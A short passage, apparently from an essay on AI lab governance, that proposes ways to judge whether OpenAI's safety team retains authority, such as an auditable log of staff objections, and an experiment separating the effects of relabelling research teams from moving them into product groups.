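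Judging whether the team has kept its authority requires different evidence. The Next Web suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the problem first. Either event would be informative, but a year without a pause could mean that the models were safe, that the team missed the danger or that managers overruled it. A log of every objection the safety staff raised, and what managers did about it, would help to tell these apart. It would be most useful if staff could add to it without their boss's approval and an outside auditor could read it.

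To separate the effects of the two remedies, a lab would have to try each one alone as well as both together. It could describe some teams' work in terms of a product without moving them, move others into product groups under their old description, do both to a third set, and leave a fourth unchanged. If the teams that were redescribed but not moved gained compute, the label would have made a difference. If only the teams that moved gained compute, the move would be the better explanation, and the lab could check their time records to see how much of the original research they were still doing.
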